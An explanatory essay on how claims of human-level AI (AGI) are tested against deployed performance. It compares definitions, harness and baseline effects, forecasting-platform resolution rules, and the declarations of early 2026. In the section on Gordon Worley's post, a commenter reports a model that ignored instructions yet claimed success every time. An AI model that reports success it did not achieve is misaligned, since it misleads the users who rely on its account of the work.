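# How claims that AI has reached human-level capability are tested against deployed performance

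## What a claim of human-level AI says, and what a test of it must settle

A human-level claim is a public statement that an AI system equals or exceeds people, either in one kind of task, such as driving a car or repairing software, or in general. The general claims are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its loosest sense means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 for a book title. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers adopted the term because they felt AI had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted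 a name for the older, broader goal.

AGI has since become a corporate target, and people who use the term in public often mean different things by it, which makes their claims hard to test. A system may do well in a laboratory and badly at work, and most users care about its deployed performance, meaning the results they get from it in ordinary use, including failures. Before anyone can compare a claim with those results, they need to know what sort of statement the claim is.

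### Forecasts, criteria and declarations

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date. Resolution criteria are the written conditions for judging whether it happened. A declaration states that it already has. People often conflate the three in public arguments about AGI, and one exchange in March 2026 contained all of them.

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed that an AI would count as AGI if it could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, whether this might happen within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000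 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

How the criterion can be tested depends on whether "could" refers to an event or an ability. A company register and a valuation are enough to settle whether an event has happened. But if the criterion is about ability, Huang can answer yes without pointing to any such company, and there is no date on which anyone could show that he was wrong.

Criteria also shape forecasts, sometimes drastically. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys that put the median arrival of machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers at 2047, but gave the full automation of labor even odds only by 2116. The surveys predate today's systems, so the dates themselves deserve little weight, but the forecasts for two events that sound almost alike were 69 years apart. A company can also declare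 that it has reached AGI without setting any criteria. The jasmi.news essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which doubts that AGI is a single threshold, includes the prediction that some company will announce it first and everybody else will argue over whether it counts.

### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The unit of measurement is paid work, but the definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts or which humans the system has to outperform. OpenAI also uses a looser phrase in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which includes no unit of measurement.

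ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), defines AGI in terms of learning. Its September 2026 paper, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at a given task, and that skill is then weak evidence of how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. If one program needs a hundred attempts to learn a new game and another needs a million to play it equally well, a test of skill cannot separate them, but under ARC Prize's definition the first is far more intelligent. No finite test can cover "any skill", and ARC Prize declined to call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI even after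 the model beat ARC Prize's human baseline for efficient play.

An older proposal, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), replaces the single threshold with a scale that rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks. They consider "Competent AGI" the closest level to what most people have meant by AGI, and they rated the leading language models of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". The paper does not list the tasks or set a pass mark for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a criticism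 by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected that the scale classes systems only as narrow or general and proposed five levels of generality instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and several kinds of memory. A system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper also calls a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year", but gives no probability.

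| Definition | What counts | Compared with | Mark for AGI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better at most of it | Which work, which humans |
| ARC Prize | Learning new skills | Humans | Any human skill, with human efficiency | How to test "any" |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the skill | 50th percentile ("Competent") | Which tasks, and how many |
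| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | 100% | Whether equal weights are right |

A system can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose office software has been trained on millions of examples from every occupation but forgets each session when it ends. If it outperformed people at most valuable work, it would satisfy the Charter. It could score no more than 90% under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, because memory storage accounts for a tenth of the marks. It would fall far short of ARC Prize's definition, because human accountants don't need a million sets of accounts to learn the trade. A new system that could learn everything at human speed but had not yet learned any occupation would meet ARC Prize's definition and fail the Charter's.

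In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4's generation of models already were AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues agreed that the range was wide but did not consider the models AGI, arguing that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. Aguilera Briones took a more systematic approach, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under the performance-based family but not under three others, and the result for the economic family was undetermined because evidence that machines were replacing labor was lacking. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that this is more an illustration than a finding,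 since he chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself.

### Five questions for any claim

Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. A reader also needs to know which system the testers ran, and who judged success and by what measure.

Naming the model only partly settles the first of these. A model runs inside a harness, the software that controls its tools, its memory and the information it receives between steps. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose the parts and users never use the model on its own. They concede that the same model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator. The effect can be large. OpenAI's *How enabling two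 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two harness settings while keeping the model the same.

Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be tested under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format and tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Different conditions can also distort comparisons between machines. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared two models' results even though they came from different harnesses.

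A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, and the choice of group can decide the outcome of a test. The average person speaks no Finnish, so even a poor Finnish translator can beat them at translating it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits broad mental abilities better than a profession. How the results are summarized also matters. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3 and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. This excludes the people who got stuck, which makes the baseline harder to match.

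The choice of tasks matters because a test that indicates broader ability in people may not do so in machines. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work. Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with the same score may not be able to, partly because such exams cannot show whether it has flexible ability or is repeating training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore call for private tasks that no developer has seen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to rephrase the questions and see whether the score holds.

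The judge may be the developer, an outside auditor, a paid grader or a customer. Aguilera Briones says that a criterion is less independent, though not necessarily false, when it comes from a firm that profits from a particular verdict. Burnell and colleagues propose that a third party audit both the tasks and the results. The measure can mislead even when the judge is honest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall on their own measure but zero for memory storage, and the total would hide a kind of amnesia.

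### From single steps to whole jobs

Many tests consist of short tasks, while most jobs consist of many steps that depend on one another. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must come out right, and a system gets each step right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole job comes out right is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

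This system would score 90% on a benchmark of single steps, but a customer would get a good result on only about a third of ten-step jobs and 12% of twenty-step jobs. To complete 90% of ten-step jobs, the system would need to get almost 99% of its steps right.

A system can succeed more often if it notices and repairs its errors. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right at the first attempt, and *c* the chance that the system catches a wrong step and repairs it before moving on. Each step then ends correctly with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If *p* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.5, that probability is 0.95, and the ten-step job succeeds about 60% of the time. If *c* rises to 0.9, the probability is 0.99, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time. But checking can also introduce errors. If the system repairs half of its errors but spoils one correct step in twenty, each step ends correctly with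 probability 0.905, and the job succeeds about 37% of the time, barely better than without checking.

The assumption that steps fail independently is also a strong one. A system might get every step right in nine jobs out of ten, but misunderstand the tenth and fail every step of it. Its success rate would still be 90% per step, and also 90% per job. The same score on single steps can therefore go with very different results on whole jobs, so testers have to run whole jobs to measure those results. They have to do the same for the human baseline, because people also make mistakes and repair them.

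Three independent attempts at the original ten-step job give a 72% chance that at least one is right. Someone or something must then identify the correct attempt, and if a person does this, the machine has not succeeded on its own.

### Lack of ability and lack of use

Deployed results always depend on both a system's ability and its surroundings, which can make the results better or worse. A program might read X-rays as well as a radiologist and still treat no patients, because the law requires a doctor's signature or the hospital's computers cannot send it the images. For reasons like these, Morris and colleagues argue that demonstrating the ability should be enough for a system to count as AGI, whether or not it is deployed. Users can also limit results. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only "Competent"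 in practice because most people found it too hard to write the prompts that produced its best work.

OpenAI calls the gap between what its tools can do and what people do with them "capability overhang". According to its *AI for human agency*, the typical power user draws on seven times as much "thinking power" as the typical user. This is some evidence of untapped ability, but OpenAI sells the tools, and the figure measures consumption rather than work completed correctly.

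Human help can make an AI system seem more capable than it is. Morris and colleagues place Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, in the "general" column of their table at level zero, "No AI". A customer who sees only the requests and answers could mistake it for a very capable machine. Similarly, if a product's staff quietly correct its output or take over when it gets stuck, its success rate measures the staff and the software together, so a fair test counts the interventions.

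Burnell and colleagues regard tests of ability and tests in deployment as complementary, because ability tests help explain failures and deployment tests help predict economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. A high score therefore cannot establish a claim about the work a system does for its users, and low use cannot refute a claim about what the system can do.

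Counting attempts helps to distinguish lack of ability from lack of use. If firms never give a system a certain job, the absence of finished jobs is little evidence about its ability. A failure counts against the system if it had the access and time that a person would have. If it failed because it could not open the right files, the buyer still has a tool that does not work, but the system might have been able to do the job with a better connection. Successes can also mislead, because people tend to give a system the jobs they already expect it to do well.

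## How forecasting platforms define and settle the arrival of AGI

Forecasting platforms ask people to predict events and later check who was right, so they have to publish resolution criteria for AGI before anyone forecasts it. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, lists tests that an AI system would have to pass. One question on Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency on future events, depends on whether OpenAI announces that it has created AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, relies on a panel's judgement. The 2026 forecasts from these questions are decades apart, partly because they are forecasts of different events.

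### Passing a list of tests

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. One is a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The system must do well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. Another test requires a score of at least 90% on Winograd problems, which depend on working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" means the trophy.

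The other two tests are an exam and a video game. The system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, using the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

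A single unified system has to do all of this. A chatbot with a game-playing program attached would not qualify, because the system should also be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress through the game.

*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the video game. But those are three different models, and the question is about one system. Newer models can probably do what the older ones did, but someone would still have to demonstrate it.

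The evidence is strongest for the SAT test. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800, and 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016. But OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether that data stayed within the limit of ten exams.

GPT-3 is a doubtful choice for the Winograd problems because it missed the 90% mark on both sets in OpenAI's own 2020 figures: it scored about 88% on the original and no more than 78% on Winogrande, which is larger and harder. Much stronger models released since then could probably pass, but it is unclear whether the test still measures anything important. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the test's designers wanted problems that no system could solve with statistics drawn from large collections of text, but statistical methods did far better than they had expected.

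The Turing test is harder to judge. GPT-4.5 persuaded most of its judges that it was human, but the conversations lasted only five minutes and the judges were students and paid online participants. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts of past contests show judges asking Winograd-type questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the four, since it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike a fixed set of exam questions, a judge who notices a weakness can keep pressing on it.

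Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for a different reason. Specialized programs had mastered the game by 2021, but they needed billions of frames of play, and the 100-hour limit allows only 21.6 million at 60 frames per second. Current general models may be able to learn it much faster, since GPT-6 Astra beat ARC Prize's human baseline for efficient play on games that were new to it. But that result doesn't show that a model can do the same on Montezuma's Revenge, and companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on a forty-year-old Atari game.

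Metaculus still listed the question as open in October 2026. No developer or independent tester had publicly shown one system passing all four tests under the stated conditions. That is weak evidence that no such system exists, because it may be that nobody has tried.

### When a test disappears

A forecasting question that depends on someone else's test can go unanswered. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the award, but the organizers last held the contest in 2019 and never awarded the medal. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as ambiguous, so none of the forecasts was right or wrong.

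The question about weakly general AI is still usable, although the contest is defunct, because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal. But a criterion that looked objective in 2020 now depends partly on the administrators' judgement of what the contest's judges would have accepted, and two careful readers could disagree about whether GPT-4.5 has already met it.

### A harder list

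Metaculus also asks when the first "general" AI system, as opposed to a "weakly general" one, will arrive. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges must ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others, with no less than 75% in any subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Finally, it must control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. As with the weaker question, one unified system must do everything.

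The robot requirement is much harder to meet than the video game requirement. A language model can take an exam once somebody gives it the questions, but assembling a car also requires hands, cameras and fine control of movement. The test therefore includes physical work, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

The tests on the list don't necessarily have to be run, so the list is less strict than it looks. Under the rules as copied on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question can be settled by a demonstration, by a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

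The answer is the date somebody first publicly described the system, even if the judgement that it qualifies comes later. If testers showed next year that a model released this year met every criterion, the answer would be a date this year. So forecasters can sensibly assign some probability to dates that have already passed.

Since 2025, the median date for weakly general AI has moved later and the one for general AI has moved earlier. On August 31, 2025, the median for weakly general AI was April 19, 2027. By October 30, according to the page that lists Anthony as the question's author, it was October 17, 2027, and the median for general AI was June 2033. In the Metaculus listing of October 2026, the median for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027, about four and a half months later than in August 2025. The median for general AI was November 8, 2030, more than two and a half years earlier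 than in October 2025.

Most of the change for general AI happened in 2026. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows that the median was still April 2033 on February 26. The medians may have moved in different directions because forecasters saw rapid progress but were still waiting for somebody to do the remaining tests on the easier list. The medians alone are not enough to confirm this, and some of the forecasts behind them may be old. The ranges are also wide, with the middle half of the probability for general AI running from March 2028 to October 2036.

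Forecast dates for the easier question have repeatedly passed without the question resolving. When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. One trader bet against it because the criteria included Montezuma's Revenge and required a unified system. The trader was apparently forecasting whether the criteria would be met rather than the general progress of AI, which was the right approach.

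### Waiting for an announcement

The Polymarket question resolves as "Yes" if OpenAI or one of its official representatives announces by December 31, 2026, that the company has created AGI. It requires no test of the system. According to the copy of the rules in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, the main evidence is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts.

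A "Yes" share in such a market pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 12 cents implies a probability of about 12%. In late 2025, The Information reported that prices on Polymarket and its largest rival, Kalshi, implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would make the announcement the following year. The Polymarket price was 12% in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Only about $78,000 had been traded by then, whereas bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million when The Information wrote about them. A price in such a small market can reflect the opinions of a few people.

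OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and remarks by its president, Greg Brockman, about an "AGI era" raised the question of whether an official representative had made the required announcement. The remarks evidently did not settle the bet at once. Four days later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) was still advertising odds on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. Taken literally, the phrase "AGI era" also falls short of the rule, since a company can say that an era has begun without saying that it has created AGI.

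Other platforms have tried to prevent this kind of dispute with stricter wording. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* goes further and lists sample sentences. A US official saying "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would count as a government declaration, but OpenAI saying it would not.

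Even strict wording leaves room for dispute. Jensen Huang's "we've achieved AGI" contains the required verb and noun, but "we" might have meant Nvidia, the industry or humanity, and a reply on a podcast may not count as an official announcement. On Polymarket, approved users propose an outcome, and if somebody disputes it, holders of the cryptocurrency UMA can vote on the answer. However, ClearMarket notes that the rules provide no way to decide between conflicting sources. If newspapers agreed that OpenAI had announced AGI and OpenAI denied it, the voters would have to choose whom to believe.

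These questions can still work well when nobody makes the claim. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved as "No", as did another Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release. Both could be settled by checking what the companies had said, without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

The outcome of a bet on an announcement may have nothing to do with the technology. OpenAI could call a modest system AGI, which would make "Yes" the winning bet, or decline to use the term for a system that met every definition. The company controls the outcome almost completely, and employees who know its plans have an advantage over other traders. The price is a forecast of what OpenAI will say, and traders seem to distinguish that from the arrival of AGI. In the same article that gave the 11% to 15% odds of an announcement,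 The Information reported that Manifold's traders thought AGI itself was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036.

### Asking a panel

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a system that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asks when most members of its expert panel will agree that such a system exists.

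In the survey, which ran in April and May 2026, the median panelist put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming that it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050. The median was 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The condition is easy to miss when somebody quotes these dates. If the chance of agreement this century is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is

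0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40%. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. But it means that the date with even odds is later than 2050.

| Question | What has to happen | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | Median September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | Median November 2030 | October 2026 |
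| Polymarket | OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | 12% | June 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

The gap of almost twenty years between the panel's and Metaculus's dates for general AI could have causes other than a difference in optimism. The panel's definition does not require AGI to assemble a car, but it does require it to outperform very good lawyers, accountants and editors at their whole jobs, so falling short in one occupation would be enough to delay its arrival. The panel also answered before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the two platforms survey different people. Nobody can tell from the medians how much each factor contributes.

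A panel is harder to fool than a list of tests. If a company trained a system to do well on well-known exams, the panelists could examine its work on other tasks and refuse to call it AGI. They could also adapt if a test disappeared. But the definition leaves them to decide how to compare a machine with the top tenth of professionals in hundreds of occupations, and they may use different standards of evidence. The vote count would be precise even if the panelists had understood the definition differently.

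The criterion also adds a delay. If an expert believes that AGI will arrive in 2035 but that most colleagues will take another five years to accept it, the expert should answer 2040. The date also depends on who is on the panel. Few people who answered in 2026 will be available to vote near the end of the century, so whoever chooses their successors will have some influence over the outcome. Still, a majority vote depends less on one person's views than the criterion in the institute's 2022 tournament, where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

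### Precise criteria and the idea of AGI

The main objection to precise criteria is that they may not match the idea they are supposed to represent. A developer might train one language model on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge until it could handle all three. If it also passed the Turing test, it would probably satisfy the question about weakly general AI, although the extra training might have made it worse at everything else. Conversely, a system might do most office jobs well, but the question would stay open if nobody had tested it on the video game.

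The harder list has attracted similar criticism. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid model, unable to develop truly new capabilities for itself, could still pass. The market gave a 76% chance that the question was too weak, but it had only seven traders. It resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

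Drift can also affect other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer is 28.1. If that period starts when the weak AGI question resolves, a long delay in testing a model on Montezuma's Revenge would shorten it even if AI progressed at the same speed.

Vague criteria avoid these problems but postpone the argument until the question has to be resolved. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* describes AGI as AI that can theoretically perform any intellectual task a human can. Nobody could test that directly, and in November 2025 a moderator tied the question to another market on the year AGI would arrive. If that market resolves "No" for 2027 and every earlier year, this one will too, but if it resolves "Yes", the moderators will still have to examine the details. A trader on the Manifold market for 2025 wanted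 a definition and refused to bet under a rule that relied on agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

Disputes continue even when questions are worded precisely. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes prediction markets and Metaculus as "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". A forecast about AGI may instead reflect how people expect words such as "announce" or "unified" to be interpreted.

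Even so, the precise questions are more useful, because a reader can check how far their criteria have drifted from AGI. The criteria for weakly general AI show that the median of September 2027 depends heavily on a Turing test and an Atari game, so a reader can give the forecast less weight. With a vague question, two forecasters may both say 2030 but mean different events, and neither can later show that the other was wrong.

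## Declaring that AGI is here: commitment or hype

Robin Sloan (2026) declared AGI in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, an essay he published in his newsletter on January 4. Sloan is a novelist and programmer who has worked with language models since 2016, whereas traders betting on an AGI announcement were waiting for a company to make one. He thought the declaration was true and would push AI companies to stop promising AGI and answer for the products they already sell. Several other people declared AGI over the next three months for their own reasons, so there is a little evidence on whether declarations have that effect.

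### Sloan's proposal

Sloan's sincere argument rests on the word "general". AlphaGo only played Go, and AlphaFold only predicted the shapes of proteins. Language models were also trained on a narrow task, but they turned out to be able to do many other things, which surprised even their builders. Sloan puts the arrival of AGI in 2020, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 beat specialized models on some language tasks and trailed them on others, so Sloan overstates its results when he describes it as outperforming them on a wide range of tasks. Still, a single model had attempted all of them.

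Sloan has no doubt that those researchers would have called the models of 2026 AGI if they had seen them. He admits that current models can't operate in most of the physical world and struggle with unfamiliar puzzles that people solve in minutes. But he argues that a system can be general without being universal, and that anyone who has started to distinguish between kinds of generality is already looking at AGI. This is a low bar, since a system that attempts almost everything and does much of it poorly is at best "Emerging AGI" on the scale from Morris and colleagues, the level they gave to the models of 2023.

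Sloan suspects that AI companies hesitate to claim AGI because they can use a goal that is always slightly out of reach to justify asking for a bit more money and electricity. Congratulating them on having reached it is therefore strategic, because the companies can then no longer point to the future and have to answer the question "what now?" about the technology people are using today.

Sloan thinks outsiders are entitled to do this because the companies don't fully understand what they have made. He used to work at Twitter, where employees used the service more than anyone else but repeatedly failed to make it clear to newcomers. A company whose product has millions of users with different purposes can't claim to know what it is for in the way that a company selling jet engines to five customers can.

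The plan only works if the companies have no other goal to turn to, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had found a more distant one weeks before the essay appeared. Windows Central quotes him proposing that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by". He then asked what came next, which is almost exactly Sloan's question, and answered superintelligence. He suggested defining it as a system that can do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president, head of a major company or director of a large laboratory.

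A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, doubted the plan for a similar reason. The reader wrote that the declaration would probably add to the hype and "worsen the eventual mess", although ideally it would embarrass people who had promised too much by making them prove their claims or drop them.

Other readers attacked the sincere argument. One compared it to giving a vague ambition a short name, finding something that fits the literal words of the name, and declaring the ambition fulfilled. Another thought the GPT-3 researchers would see the models of 2026 as better versions of their own that still make false statements and still can't remember what they learn in use. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, which partly supports the second objection.

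### Other declarations of early 2026

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital also declared in January that AGI had arrived. Its *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and applies the term to agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task over many steps. In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks when the titles prove uninformative, checks who has a following on Twitter, and after 31 minutes has one name and a draft email. The example ends before anyone could tell whether the candidate was interested or suitable. Sequoia concedes that its definition will not settle philosophical debates and that agents sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path".

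Gordon Worley's *AGI is Here* (2026) appeared on the forum LessWrong in February, a little over two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3. Worley listed four abilities he would probably have required of AGI in 2018: reasoning about new things, making plans, achieving goals (including intermediate ones it sets for itself) and being able to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". He considered the first three beyond serious dispute and the fourth debatable, because the models could not make a peanut butter sandwich. He blamed that on their harnesses and expected robotics to solve it. He called this level of ability "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough to deserve the label.

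Worley wrote the criteria down after seeing the systems he thought met them, and the fourth requires only an attempt. He also used the models every day for coding, and several commenters thought this had misled him. One said the models' competence dropped sharply in other areas, and another was willing to bet that Opus 4.6 would not be good enough outside code and mathematics.

One commenter tried to get a model to extract and reformat sections of books, but it ignored numbered instructions and claimed success every time. The commenter suggested that Worley was mistaking a model with a patient, skilled user for AGI. Worley replied that he did "bridge gaps a lot", and that the models could work entirely alone only on narrow tasks. Their experiences don't contradict each other, because the commenter seems to have used Google's Gemini 3.1 through a simple web interface, while Worley used other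 models in a harness built for programming, with several hundred lines of his own instructions.

The same month, four academics made the most careful case that AGI is here. Their Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), uses the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, who described the argument for their university, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman abilities.

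Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that the leading models have reached the first two, and they don't insist on the third because hardly any human would qualify. People infer one another's intelligence from behavior, and Chen and colleagues want the same rule for machines. They also argue that a model that makes things up can still be intelligent, just as a person with false memories can.

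Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* criticized this argument. Daniel Story noticed that the definition refers to human tasks, yet Chen and colleagues dismiss tasks requiring a body as a human-centered bias. Tim Maudlin objected to the rule about behavior. He gave the example of a shopper who can usually recognize fruit at a glance but should look more closely after learning that many people make imitations. Maudlin thinks it is similarly reasonable to ask more of a machine built to produce humanlike answers than of a person who gives the same answers.

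When Jensen Huang declared in March that AGI is here, he was answering a definition proposed by Lex Fridman. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Fridman defined AGI as a system able to do Huang's own job, with running a billion-dollar company as the test, and called this a "ridiculous definition perhaps". When Fridman asked whether an AI could really run such a company, Huang said only that it was "possible". He imagined an agent creating a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each before it went out of business.

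Three billion such customers would bring in $1.5 billion in revenue, but Fridman had asked for a company worth more than $1 billion, and few buyers would pay that much for an app that was about to fail. Fridman's definition also included building a team and finding customers, but the agent in Huang's story would not need to manage a team or keep customers. Kahn adds that few AI researchers accept the definition, because a system might build a successful business without many human abilities.

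| Declaration | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan, January | Language models since GPT-3 | None specified | Earlier single-purpose programs | Any wide range | Sloan, or anybody else |
| Sequoia Capital, January | Agents, especially for coding | One recruiting example | A great recruiter | "Figure things out" | The firm |
| Worley, February | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 | Daily use, mainly for code | A junior engineer | Most human tasks, attempted | Worley |
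| Chen and colleagues, February | Leading language models | Results from many tests | Individual people, including experts | Conversation, exams, research problems | The four academics |
| Huang, March | AI agents | An imagined business | Founders of internet companies | Earning $1 billion, perhaps briefly | Huang |

Only Chen and colleagues rely on tests that other people ran and scored. None of the five declarations reports how often a system completed a whole job for its users, which a test of deployed performance would require.

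### Whether good answers are enough

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered Chen and colleagues first in a short reply in Nature, then at length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the subject. They say AGI originally meant robust competence in new and varied situations, and they cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They consider high scores on known tests a weaker achievement, especially since developers now train models on the tests or close imitations of them.

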